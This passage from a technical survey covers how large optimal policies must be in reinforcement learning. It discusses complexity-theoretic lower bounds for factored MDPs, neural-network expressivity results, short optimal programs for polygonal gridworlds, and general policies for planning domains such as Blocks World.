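Below the boundary, the first agent's optimal policy has no simple exact form. Let f(x) be the state that this agent leaves behind when it starts from x. Lu and Li proved that as x grows, the ratio f(x)/x keeps moving between two different limits. This means f is not a "tame" function, a class that includes all functions with a finite definition in terms of arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and case distinctions. Therefore no finite ReLU or sigmoid network is exactly optimal. Such a network may still come extremely close, since the theorem gives no lower bound on the loss from approximation. The table suggests that this loss can be small, since a policy with seven sloped steps comes within 0.3% of the best-known cost.

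Zhu and Başar study chains of more than two agents, each of which sees only a noisy version of the state that its predecessor left. Finding the best policies is not straightforward even when all agents except the last must use linear ones. One three-agent case has three local minima, and the best one changes abruptly as the variance of the initial state grows.

A single agent without memory is in a similar position, because it can pass on what it saw earlier only through its effect on the state. Zhu and Başar cite a result by Lipsa and Martins for such an agent in a problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Over a long enough horizon, a policy that uses only two input values can beat the best linear policy.

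## How large must an optimal policy be when the environment has a short description?

If certain unproved but widely believed assumptions of complexity theory hold, some factored MDPs have no good policy that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. Liberatore proved this for exactly optimal policies, and Eric Allender, Sanjeev Arora and three co-authors independently proved a stronger result that also covers approximately optimal policies.

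### A bet on a formula

Liberatore's MDPs encode the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses over n variables. A clause joins three literals with "or", as in "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

An episode of the MDP for n variables has four stages:

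1. Each time the agent plays "draw", the environment picks one of the 2n literals at random and adds it to the state. After 3(2n)³ draws, the state holds (2n)³ clauses, which leaves enough room for every formula over these variables.
2. The agent bets "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".
3. The environment tosses a fair coin for each variable, which produces a random assignment.
4. The bet pays out. "Unsatisfiable" always pays 2. "Satisfiable" pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment makes the formula true, and 1 otherwise.

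With three variables, the agent draws 648 literals, which make 216 clauses, and then bets on whether the formula is satisfiable. Betting "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. Betting "satisfiable" pays 16 if a random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 otherwise, with all eight assignments equally likely. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the "satisfiable" bet always pays 1, so the other bet is better. If exactly one assignment works, the "satisfiable" bet is worth 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875, and each further satisfying assignment adds 1.875. The optimal policy therefore bets "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same holds for every n, because a single satisfying assignment contributes 2ⁿ⁺¹/2ⁿ = 2 to the expected payout and the other assignments add nearly 1. *The Size of MDP Factored Policies* (Liberatore, 2002) presents an earlier version of the construction with simpler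 payouts, in which "unsatisfiable" pays 1 at once and the other bet is worth either 0 or at least 2.

For three variables there are 6⁶⁴⁸ possible lists of literals, a number with 505 digits. But a state fits into about 2,000 bits, and small circuits compute the transition probabilities and the payouts. The policy is the only part of the problem that might need a large circuit.

### Why a small policy would be surprising

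The MDP depends only on the number of variables, n. Each formula with n variables is a state, so a single policy must bet correctly on all of them. If a polynomial-size circuit computed the optimal policy, we could decide whether any formula is satisfiable by writing it as a state, repeating clauses to fill the space, and checking the circuit's bet.

Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a fast algorithm can check, reduces to satisfiability. Small optimal policies would therefore put all of NP in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length. The time needed to find each circuit does not matter, because membership in P/poly requires only that the circuit exists.

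Older hardness proofs for factored MDPs did not have this consequence. Suppose we gave each formula its own MDP, in which the agent bets on that formula alone. Acting optimally would be just as hard, but the optimal policy would be a single fixed bet. Liberatore lets a designer study the MDP for as long as they like before the state arrives. The theorem shows that even unlimited preparation does not help if its result has to be small and quick to use. This applies to every data structure of polynomial size from which an algorithm can compute the next action in polynomial time, including circuits, decision trees, neural networks and programs. Memory does not help either, because the state already records the whole history.

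Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if NP lay in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Most complexity theorists believe that longer chains of alternations express harder problems, so NP probably does not lie in P/poly. Satisfiability asks only whether there is a solution, while a statement such as "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is quick to check, has one alternation. If satisfiability had small circuits, we could rewrite this statement as "there is a circuit that, for every x, outputs a y such that R(x, y)", because a circuit that decides satisfiability can also be used to find a solution by fixing one variable at a time. This swaps the two quantifiers, and the same trick shortens any longer chain to two. *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*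 (2026) proves that the hierarchy would shrink further. In its proof, one hint string per input length is enough to answer every question of that length, and restricted procedures can generate and recognise the hint.

Nobody has proved that NP lies outside P/poly, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. The nearest recent advance is on VP versus VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. In November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the two classes differ. Their results show that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had seen VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) quotes the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade as saying that P versus NP itself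 still needs new methods.

### How much the betting MDP excludes

Liberatore's theorem implies that the size of an optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial. An optimal policy can still be far smaller than the table. A circuit that tries all 2ⁿ assignments bets optimally and has size about 2ⁿ times a polynomial. With three variables, the circuit tries eight assignments, whereas the table needs a row for each of the 6⁶⁴⁸ lists.

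The proof also requires the policy to be exactly optimal. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 216 clauses with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Satisfiable formulas are very rare, so the short policy "always bet unsatisfiable" loses less than 10⁻¹¹ of the best expected reward. Liberatore left open the case of approximately optimal policies.

### The policy as a prover

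*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) settled the approximate case using interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time. For example, to check a claim that a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the verifier can pick random edges and ask the prover for the colours at their ends. It rejects if the two colours are equal or if an answer contradicts an earlier one. In general, some prover must always convince the verifier of a true statement, and every prover must fail with overwhelming probability on a false one.

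Papers by Carsten Lund and colleagues and by Adi Shamir had shown that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

Allender and colleagues turn the verifier into an MDP. The state is the verifier's complete configuration, including its memory. At some steps the agent chooses a bit to send to the verifier, at others the environment tosses a coin for the verifier, and at the rest the verifier performs one step of its computation. The agent earns a reward only if the verifier accepts. A policy is therefore a strategy for the prover, and its expected reward is proportional to the probability that the verifier accepts.

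This MDP has a short, regular description. One step of a computation changes only a small part of the memory, so each bit of the next state depends on a constant number of current bits. The reward depends on a single bit. The statement is part of the starting state, as the formula was in the betting MDP, so one policy must work for every statement of a given length.

Suppose that a small circuit computes a policy that earns at least 1% of the best possible reward from every starting state. To test a statement, we can run the verifier against this circuit 1,000 times and judge the statement true if the verifier accepts at least once. If the statement is true, the verifier accepts each run with probability at least 1%, so it rejects all 1,000 with probability at most about 0.00004. If the statement is false, the verifier almost never accepts. With more runs and a more careful verifier, errors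 become so unlikely that one fixed sequence of coin tosses gives the right answer for every statement of a given length. Building that sequence into the circuit gives a polynomial-size circuit for a PSPACE problem.

The argument still works if the policy earns only a fraction 1/p(n) of the optimum for some polynomial p, since we can run the verifier more often. So if PSPACE does not lie in P/poly, there is a family of factored MDPs in which, for infinitely many sizes n, no polynomial-size circuit comes within a polynomial factor of the optimum. This assumption is safer than Liberatore's, because PSPACE contains NP. Under the stronger assumption that some PSPACE problems have no interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, Allender and colleagues show that polynomial-size circuits cannot come within an exponential factor.

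Allender and colleagues also point out that we can choose the PSPACE problem so that every small policy does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states. This follows from an earlier result relating worst cases to average cases.

### A limit on what exists

Allender and colleagues show that no small network acts well in their family of MDPs, so more training data, a better optimiser or more computation for planning cannot produce one. Planning in factored MDPs was already known to be hard before either proof, but good policies could still have been small and only hard to find. Colourings of graphs are like this: every graph that three colours can colour has a short description of its colouring, with one colour per vertex, even though the colouring may be hard to find. If good policies were similar, a designer with enough computing power could find one once and then use it with little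 computation.

The agent can still store the environment's description and work out each action when it needs one, but Liberatore shows that it may then have to solve an NP-hard problem at each step.

Both theorems rest on unproved assumptions, and Liberatore showed why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In an MDP with polynomially many steps, an algorithm can find the best action by exploring the possible futures one after another, which takes a long time but only polynomial memory. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm could also find the best action, and a small circuit could compute it. An unconditional proof that some optimal policies must be large would therefore also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which has been an open problem for decades. The same argument holds under the weaker assumption that PSPACE lies in P/poly. For MDPs with polynomially many steps,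 small near-optimal policies always exist if and only if PSPACE lies in P/poly, so Allender and colleagues' assumption cannot be weakened.

The theorems also concern constructed families of environments whose states can encode any formula or any stage of a computation. The right action depends on the answer to a hard question about that formula or computation. The theorems imply nothing about an environment such as the ring of computers that an administrator reboots, and some environments are guaranteed to have short optimal programs.

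In POMDPs, large policies can be necessary even when the environment's description lists every state. Liberatore recounts a 1987 theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that, for these explicit POMDPs, no algorithm can always compute optimal actions from notes of polynomial length unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories, rather than the number of states as in a factored MDP.

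### Evaluating and finding small policies

When the best policy may be too large for memory, a designer can look for the best policy that fits. Liberatore studied how hard this is when the policy is a circuit and the number of steps is polynomial.

Even evaluating a given policy is hard. Given a logical formula, we can build an MDP in which the policy always plays the same action, which sets the next variable by a coin toss. The agent earns 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula, so its expected reward is the fraction of assignments that do. Deciding whether this fraction reaches one half is a question about the majority of assignments, and PP is the class of problems that reduce to such a majority question. Deciding whether a small policy's expected reward exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, which means that it belongs to PP and is as hard as any problem in it.

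An algorithm could look for a good small policy by guessing a circuit of the allowed size and then evaluating it. NP^PP is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve in this way if it can check its guess with a device that instantly answers majority questions. Liberatore proved that finding a good small policy is complete for this class. In the MDPs from the proof, the agent sets some of the variables in a formula and coin tosses set the rest. The question is whether the agent can set its variables so that at least half of the coin results satisfy the formula. With the formula "x and (y₁ or y₂)", it can do so by setting x to true, because the coins then satisfy the formula with probability 3/4.

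Deciding whether a policy with a given reward exists is PSPACE-hard when the policy can be any size. Limiting its size makes the problem slightly easier, because an algorithm can write down the whole policy before evaluating it. This gives another proof that some optimal policies are large. If all of them were small, the limit would make no difference, and PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. This proof uses a different assumption than the betting MDP proof does, and Liberatore notes that the method also works for other data structures.

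A value function, which gives the expected reward from each state, is easier to check than a policy. If each action has a short list of possible outcomes, any mistake in a value function can be found at a single state, where the stated value differs from the reward plus the average value of the next states. Naming that state refutes the function, whereas an error in a policy's claimed reward may be spread thinly over all its possible runs. Checking a value function is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Deciding whether there is a value function of limited size that yields a given reward is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably easier than the same question about policies.

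If the two questions differ in difficulty, some small policies have no small value function, so a search among small value functions can miss them. A version of the coin-toss MDP illustrates the gap. Its starting state contains the formula, as in the betting MDP, and the agent's only action is "set the next variable". The policy is trivial because the agent never has a choice. The value of a starting state is the fraction of assignments that satisfy its formula, and a small circuit that computes this value would answer every majority question of that length.

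### Models that are simpler than their policies

Work on neural networks has compared the same three objects: the model (the transitions and rewards), the optimal policy and the optimal value function. For the value function, it mostly uses the Q-function Q(s, a), which Q-learning estimates.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an MDP whose state s is a single number between 0 and 1. Let γ be the discount factor and H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. One action replaces s with 2s and the other replaces it with 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, in both cases dropping the whole-number part. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and a small penalty for taking the second action. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of s with at most three pieces.

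The MDP is easier to understand if we write s in binary. The reward is the first digit after the point, and doubling deletes that digit and moves the others one place forward. Adding 2⁻ᴴ changes the digit in place H, which the agent will collect H steps later. Ignoring carries, the best policy turns an upcoming 0 into a 1. The exact optimal policy adds 2⁻ᴴ if and only if digit H + 1 of s is 0.

As s runs from 0 to 1, digit H + 1 alternates, so the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Even a piecewise linear policy that earns only 92% of the optimum needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can earn that much. The value function is a fractal, so it has infinitely many pieces.

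Yet the optimal action depends on only one binary digit of the state. If the agent receives the state as a string of bits, one NOT gate computes that action. A ReLU network with about H layers could also extract the digit by folding the interval repeatedly. The exponential size comes from treating the state as a real number and keeping the network shallow. However, Dong and colleagues found that deep networks that imitate repeated applications of the Bellman operator were hard to train, even on a toy problem.

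They also generated 1,000 random MDPs on the same interval to check whether complicated policies arise without careful design. With ten steps and dynamics of at most four pieces, 8.6% of these MDPs had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they made the random dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. One generated MDP has an optimal policy with 765 pieces and a Q-function with about 40,000. Deep Q-learning did not find a near-optimal policy for it, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. A two-layer network of that width can have enough pieces for the policy but too few for the exact Q-function.

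Dong and colleagues' remedy is to plan a few steps ahead with a learned model and use the Q-function only for the steps after that. In their constructed MDP, planning k steps ahead divides the number of pieces the Q-function needs by about 2ᵏ, although a naive planner must try 2ᵏ action sequences. In the generated MDP, three steps of planning were enough for near-optimal reward. They did not find a realistic environment in which a sufficiently large network fails. On simulated robots, planning sped up learning but brought no further improvement once ordinary training had converged.

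### Policies that are simpler than their values

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measured the size of the model and the Q-function by circuits instead of linear pieces. Their simplest example amounts to a row of n lamps in which the agent picks two lamps to switch at each step and earns 1 whenever all the lamps are off. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the transitions and rewards. However, the agent can earn a reward only if the number of lit lamps is even, so computing the value function requires determining whether that number is even. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot do this, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

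The result is much weaker than those of Liberatore and Allender and colleagues in another respect. A circuit whose depth can grow with n needs only about n gates to compute whether the number of lit lamps is even, so the value function has a small circuit, though not a shallow one. Zhu and colleagues do not analyse policies, but a good policy for this MDP is easy to write. It switches off the first two lit lamps, and if fewer than two are lit, it names the same lamp twice, which changes nothing. A constant-depth circuit can compute this policy because choosing an action does not require computing whether the policy will succeed.

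Feng and Zhong's *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* compares the complexity of the model, the optimal policy and the optimal value function. In one construction, the starting state contains a formula. The agent can give up for a reward of 0.5, or choose an assignment and earn 1 if it satisfies the formula. Choosing the best first action requires knowing whether the formula is satisfiable, so the policy and the value function are both hard to compute, while constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute the model.

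In another environment, the state contains a circuit with fixed inputs and a list of the gate values worked out so far. At each step the agent names a gate, and the environment fills in its value if the values of that gate's inputs are known. The agent earns a reward of 1 once the output gate has the value 1. An optimal policy only has to name an unevaluated gate whose inputs are known, which a constant-depth circuit can do. The starting state has value 1 if the circuit outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Computing this value is P-complete, so parallel computation probably cannot speed it up greatly. A polynomial-size circuit can still compute it by evaluating the gates in order, so here too the value function is believed to need a deep circuit, but it does not need an enormous one.

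The comparison also depends on the type of circuit or network used. Zhu and colleagues' broader class of examples relies on the majority function, which polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute. Feng and Zhong point out that neural networks with a fixed number of layers compute majorities easily, so the gap in those examples disappears for networks. The gap in Feng and Zhong's own examples remains if some problems in P are too hard for constant-depth circuits with majority gates.

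| Environment | Model | Optimal policy | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a formula (Liberatore) | small | more than polynomial* | more than polynomial* |
| Doubling a number (Dong and colleagues) | at most 3 linear pieces per action | 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces | infinitely many pieces |
| Lamps (Zhu and colleagues) | small and shallow | small and shallow | small but not shallow |
| Evaluating a circuit (Feng and Zhong) | small and shallow | small and shallow | small but not shallow* |
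| Random assignment to a formula | small | no choice to make | more than polynomial* |

The asterisks mark results that depend on unproved assumptions.

Feng and Zhong conclude that the model tends to be the simplest of the three objects, followed by the policy and then the value function. The second comparison is proven for environments with only polynomially many actions. There, the policy is never much more complicated than the Q-function, because a circuit for the Q-function becomes a circuit for the policy with a few more layers that compare the actions' values and pick the largest.

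The model's place in the ordering varies. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, however complicated the transitions are. Feng and Zhong regard such cases as pathological, but milder versions are common. For example, a robot that sorts parcels may move in front of a window. A model of everything it sees would then have to predict the weather, even though neither the policy nor the value function depends on the weather.

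Experiments on simulated robots give the ordering some support. Zhu and colleagues fitted networks of the same size to the transitions, the rewards and the Q-function in five environments, and the Q-function had by far the largest relative error in all five. Feng and Zhong, who also included the policy, report results that agree with their theory in four environments. Neither group could compute the true optimal Q-function. Zhu and colleagues used one learned by a standard algorithm, so that algorithm's errors may explain part of the difficulty of fitting it.

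### Storing the policy or the value

When an agent has few actions, these results favour storing the policy over the Q-function if the aim is to act well using little space. The policy never needs much more space than the Q-function, and sometimes needs far less.

The value function has the advantage that we can check it one state at a time. It also gives the agent's expected return, which can be the hard part to compute. In the circuit MDP, the policy can work through the gates without using the circuit's output, but computing a value function that reflects the output requires evaluating the whole circuit.

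An agent that chooses actions by comparing scores does not need the scores to be true values. In the lamp example, scoring each action by minus the number of lamps still lit afterward leads to an optimal policy, although this score does not indicate whether the agent can succeed. Any small policy can be represented by a small score function that assigns 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to all others. The lower bounds on value functions therefore apply only to methods that have to learn correct values. Standard Q-learning is one of these, because it builds each estimate on the estimates for later states. It may use most of its capacity to represent differences between states that do not affect the agent's actions.

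If every optimal policy is large and there are few actions, no small score function can select optimal actions, because computing and comparing its scores would be a small policy. The agent can instead keep the model and plan, as in model predictive control, or combine a short planning horizon with a rough value function, as Dong and colleagues do. In the MDPs of Liberatore and of Allender and colleagues, planning far enough ahead to act well takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, under the same assumptions used to show that the policy is large.

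## Which environments guarantee a short optimal program?

The factored MDPs of Liberatore and of Allender and colleagues have short descriptions but, under the assumptions of their theorems, no short good policies. More structure in the environment can guarantee a short optimal program. Shabadi and colleagues proved that every gridworld in a certain two-dimensional class has an optimal program whose number of instructions depends only on the number of regions in the map.

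Each of these gridworlds is a square divided into convex polygons, called regions. Each region allows some of the directions left, right, up and down, and every mixture of those it allows, so a region that allows right and up also allows all the diagonals in between. A move is a straight line inside one region in an allowed direction. The agent starts at a given point and has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible, regardless of their length. Nothing is random. There are infinitely many states, because a position is a pair of real numbers, but a list of polygons and directions describes the whole environment.

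### One action per region

The simplest short policy is a table with one action per region. This works for a gridworld called the spiral, a square of side 28 with a small triangular target in the middle and four regions around it. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves right in the bottom region, up in the right region, left in the top region and down in the left region. Each lap ends two units further right and two units higher than it began. After six laps, one more move to the right reaches the target, for a total of 25 moves.

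One action per region is not enough in the "double pass" gridworld, where the shortest path crosses a triangle in the middle twice, first to the right and later to the left. A shortest path never visits the same point twice, so a policy that reads the agent's exact position still needs no memory. But a policy that sees only the region needs one bit of memory to tell the two crossings apart. An earlier version of the paper, *Theoretical foundations for programmatic reinforcement learning* (2024), suggests splitting the triangle in two, which makes one action per region enough again.

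### The subgoal language

The final version keeps the regions unchanged and uses a richer language. It was inspired by a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. The mouse explored a maze until it found the exit, and on later runs it went straight there because switches under the floor had recorded where it had to turn.

A program in this language is a sequence of Do-Until blocks. Each block repeats its instructions until the agent reaches a particular edge, the local goal. Each instruction applies when the agent is on a given segment of an edge, and lists one or more target segments in order. The agent heads for the first target it can reach in one move. If it can reach several points of that target, it chooses the one nearest to a "preference", one of the target's two endpoints.

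The program for the spiral has eleven lines and one block, which runs until the agent reaches the target's edge between (13, 13) and (14, 12). The four diagonals in the table are the borders between the outer regions.

| Agent is on | Target segment | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-left diagonal, (0, 0) to (13, 13) | Edge of the target region, if one move reaches it | (13, 13) |
| | Otherwise lower-right diagonal, (14, 12) to (26, 0) | (14, 12) |
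| Lower-right diagonal | Upper-right diagonal, (14, 14) to (28, 28) | (14, 14) |
| Upper-right diagonal | Upper-left diagonal, (14, 14) to (0, 28) | (0, 28) |
| Upper-left diagonal | Lower-left diagonal | (0, 0) |

From (0, 0) the agent cannot reach the target's edge, which is 12 units higher, because the bottom region allows only right and down. It therefore heads for the lower-right diagonal. On later laps it could also drift down along the way, but the preference for (14, 12) makes it go straight right. On the first lap it goes to (26, 0), (26, 26), (2, 26) and (2, 2). After the sixth lap it is at (12, 12), and it then moves right to (14, 12), a corner of the target.

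If the square had side 2,800 and each lap still gained two units, the agent would need 699 laps and 2,797 moves. The program would still have eleven lines, with different coordinates.

The loop in this program adds nothing to the table with one action per region, since an agent that consults a table after every move also goes round in laps. Blocks become useful when the agent has to act differently on a second visit. The running block serves as memory, like the memory state of a Mealy machine, so an early block can send the agent to the right across the triangle and a later one can send it to the left.

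### Building the program from a shortest path

The construction has two steps. The first is a search backwards from the edges of the target region. For each segment found so far, the search takes the region on the other side and finds every point on that region's edges from which one move reaches the segment. It keeps the points it had not already found as new segments. The search only has to consider moves from edge to edge because regions and sets of directions are convex, so a single move can replace any path between two points of the same region.

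In the spiral, one step back from the target's edge gives the segment from (12, 12) to (13, 13) on the lower-left diagonal. Four more steps back, a full lap, give the segment from (10, 10) to (11, 11). The 25th segment runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and contains the start, so the minimum is 25 moves.

The second step follows this chain of segments from the start to the target and turns it into a program. When the path meets an edge for the first time, the algorithm opens a new block. When the path repeats a move from one edge to another within a block, the algorithm merges the new target segment with the old one and sets the preference according to which side the new segment lies on. One instruction then covers every lap. On the spiral this gives four blocks, because the first lap meets four new edges, and the last block does the remaining laps. The eleven-line program is a tidier version of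 this one.

Merging works because a loop in the plane separates an inside from an outside. If a path has gone round once, come back to the same edge, and is now spiralling inwards, it cannot have visited any edge inside the loop earlier, since it would have had to cross itself or pass through points from which the search had already found a shorter way. When the path leaves the loop, it must therefore meet a new edge, which opens a new block. Each block therefore contains at most one loop, however many laps the path makes.

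### Counting the instructions

The number of edges limits the number of blocks. Shabadi and colleagues allow one edge for each pair of regions, so there are at most |Regions|² blocks.

When the m-th block runs, the path has met only m edges, so the block needs instructions for at most m edges. For a given edge and a region next to it, they count at most six targets:

- two for moves that enter the region and leave it by the same edge, which happens at most twice;
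- two for regions that allow only horizontal or only vertical movement;
- two for a loop, one to continue it and one to leave it.

An edge borders at most two regions, which gives twelve targets per edge and at most 12m instructions in the m-th block. The total is at most

12 × (1 + 2 + … + |Regions|²),

which is of order |Regions|⁴.

The bound for the spiral's five regions is 12 × 325 = 3,900 instructions, although eleven lines are enough. Much of this gap comes from overcounting edges. Two convex regions share at most one edge, so by Euler's formula a flat map with three or more regions has at most 3|Regions| − 6 shared edges. A path crosses only shared edges, so the same argument gives a bound of order |Regions|². For a map with 668 regions, this lowers the bound from over a trillion instructions to about 24 million.

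Shabadi and colleagues also ran the construction on generated maps with up to 668 regions. Program size grew almost in proportion to map size. The programs save the agent from planning, but each took more bytes than its map, from 4% more on one of the larger maps to 92% more on the spiral, which has 14 regions in this test. The largest program took about 700,000 bytes, roughly 1,000 per region, so the storage format probably accounts for much of its size.

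The theorem counts every segment as one unit, although its endpoints are numbers that may need many digits. If the corners of all regions have coordinates that are fractions with denominator D, a segment on a path with p segments takes space of order pD log D at most. The number of regions does not limit p. The wide spiral, for example, has five regions but takes 2,797 moves. Slanted edges can also increase the number of digits. If each lap divides some distance by three, the denominator after 100 laps has 159 binary digits. The number of instructions is therefore independent of the path's length, but the space they take can grow with it.

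### Three dimensions, chance and near-optimal programs

Even in the plane, the backward search may run forever. Suppose each lap doubles the agent's distance x from the end of an edge, and the agent escapes to the target once x is at least 1. The search finds the points from 1/2 to 1, then those from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. It gets ever closer to 0 but never shows that an agent starting at 0 stays there and never escapes.

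We can calculate where the laps lead instead of following them. One lap changes a position x to ax + b for fixed numbers a and b, and the position that a lap leaves unchanged, b/(1 − a), shows whether the agent moves towards the exit. *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, gives a decision procedure for maps in which each region has one fixed direction. *On the Decidability of the Reachability Problem for Planar Differential Inclusions*, by Asarin, Schneider and Yovine, extends this to regions that allow a range of directions. They showed that if a path crosses itself, the agent can cut out the loop, because the direction of the shortcut is a mixture of two directions it has already used. Every remaining path is a finite list of edges and repeated simple loops, and there are finitely many such lists if we ignore how often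 each loop repeats. Their proof excludes regions that a path can enter and leave by the same edge. Gridworlds permit such regions, and *Relaxing Goodness is Still Good*, by Pace and Schneider, removes the restriction.

In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide whether the agent can reach the target, because such systems can simulate any Turing machine, as Asarin and Maler recount in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*. This doesn't rule out short optimal programs. The problem is undecidable even when each region has a single direction, and then the agent has no choices, so "follow the arrows" is optimal whenever the target is reachable. The proof for two dimensions fails here because a loop in space has no inside. A path can leave a loop and return to any edge it has already used, so nothing limits the number of blocks.

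The theorem does not cover random transitions either. A program has instructions only for the edges on one shortest path from one starting point. If the agent's wheels slipped, as they do in the corridor, it could land on an edge with no instruction. A policy for that case has to cover every edge the agent might land on and account for the risk of slipping again.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) addresses the open question of smaller, near-optimal programs with a bound for programs that make scheduling decisions. The gap between the best program of depth d and the best policy shrinks exponentially as d grows, provided that the program's conditions partition the states in a suitable geometric way. The bound depends mostly on this condition, which amounts to assuming that the language can separate the states that need different actions. The gap may also shrink much more slowly with program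 length than with depth, because a program of depth d can have up to 2ᵈ branches. *DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs, has no such bound and may settle on a readable but suboptimal program when a task needs loops, which its language lacks.

### One policy for every instance of a planning domain

Planning research instead looks for a single policy of fixed length that works in infinitely many environments. A planning domain defines types of facts and actions, such as "block A is on block B" and "put A on the table". An instance adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) defines a general policy as one that reaches the goal from the initial state of every instance in a class, whatever the number of objects. *GenePlan* (2026) uses a looser notion, a program that reads an instance and returns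 a whole plan. Such a program may search before returning a plan, so it can be slow even if it is short.

Blocks World is the standard example. An agent moves one block at a time and has to rearrange some towers into others. Call a block settled if it and everything below it are already in their final places. A general policy needs two rules:

1. If an unsettled block is on top of another block and has nothing on it, put it on the table.
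2. Otherwise, take an unsettled block from the table and put it in its final place on a settled block.

Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, so a table for a single goal needs that many rows. Each further block multiplies the number by more than ten, but the two rules stay the same.

According to *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), a policy of this kind solves a class of instances if and only if it is closed (it always has a next move until it reaches the goal), safe (it never enters a state from which the goal is out of reach) and acyclic (it never returns to an earlier state). The two rules meet all three conditions. They are closed because one of them always applies until every block is settled, and safe because the agent can undo any move in Blocks World. They are acyclic because every move lowers a total that counts two points for each unsettled block on top of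 another block and one point for each unsettled block on the table. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) uses functions like this total to represent policies, since any function that falls at every step until the goal defines a general policy that works.

The policy isn't optimal. If block C is on A and belongs on B, which is free, the policy first puts C on the table and takes two moves instead of one. It never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves, though, because it moves each unsettled block at most twice and every plan must move each of them at least once.

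No small improvement to the rules can close this gap completely. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* points out that Blocks World has no optimal general policy because finding the shortest plan is intractable there, as in many domains where finding some plan is easy. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and the state and goal together describe the whole puzzle, so Liberatore's argument about the betting MDP applies here too. The gridworlds avoid this problem because each program has to handle only one map and one start.

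In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) looked for a property of a domain that guarantees a small policy. They work backwards from the goal with rules that list subgoals in order. To clear block B when A is on it, for example, the agent first clears A, then empties its hand and then lifts A. It empties its hand after clearing A because clearing A may fill it. The width of a rule is the number of earlier conditions that the agent has to protect while it works on the next one. Here the width is 1, since A has to stay clear while the agent empties its hand. Nothing else needs protection, because an agent that clears A in the shortest way won't move A itself.

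If rules of width k solve a problem and meet some further conditions, a search finds a shortest plan in about Nᵏ⁺¹ steps, where N is the number of possible facts. Mao and colleagues show that the width stays constant as the number of objects grows in Blocks World and in Logistics, a package delivery domain. This doesn't contradict the hardness of optimal planning in Blocks World, because they consider goals with a single fact, such as "B is clear". The shortest way to clear one block is easy to find, and planning becomes hard when all the blocks must be arranged at once.

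Constant width also limits the size of a neural network that represents the policy. Mao and colleagues use relational networks, which apply the same weights to every object, so the number of weights stays fixed as objects are added. The number of layers may still have to grow. To clear the bottom block of a twenty-block tower, the agent has to start at the top, but ten layers cannot connect the bottom with the top if each layer passes information only between blocks that touch. If the input already lists which blocks are above which, a fixed number of layers is enough. More generally, a fixed depth is possible when a small circuit can pick the right rule in each state, but a person or a learning algorithm usually has to supply that circuit.

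Sokoban lacks this structure. The agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and placing one box can block the way for another. Mao and colleagues conclude that no network of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general.

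## Which notations keep a policy short enough to inspect?

The eleven-line program for the spiral and the two rules for Blocks World are short because their notations suit their problems. Written as tables of states and actions, both policies would be enormous or infinite. Counting memory states does not capture this difference because, as Randour points out, it treats the rule that picks actions as a lookup table and ignores any pattern in it.

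### A grid with many optimal policies

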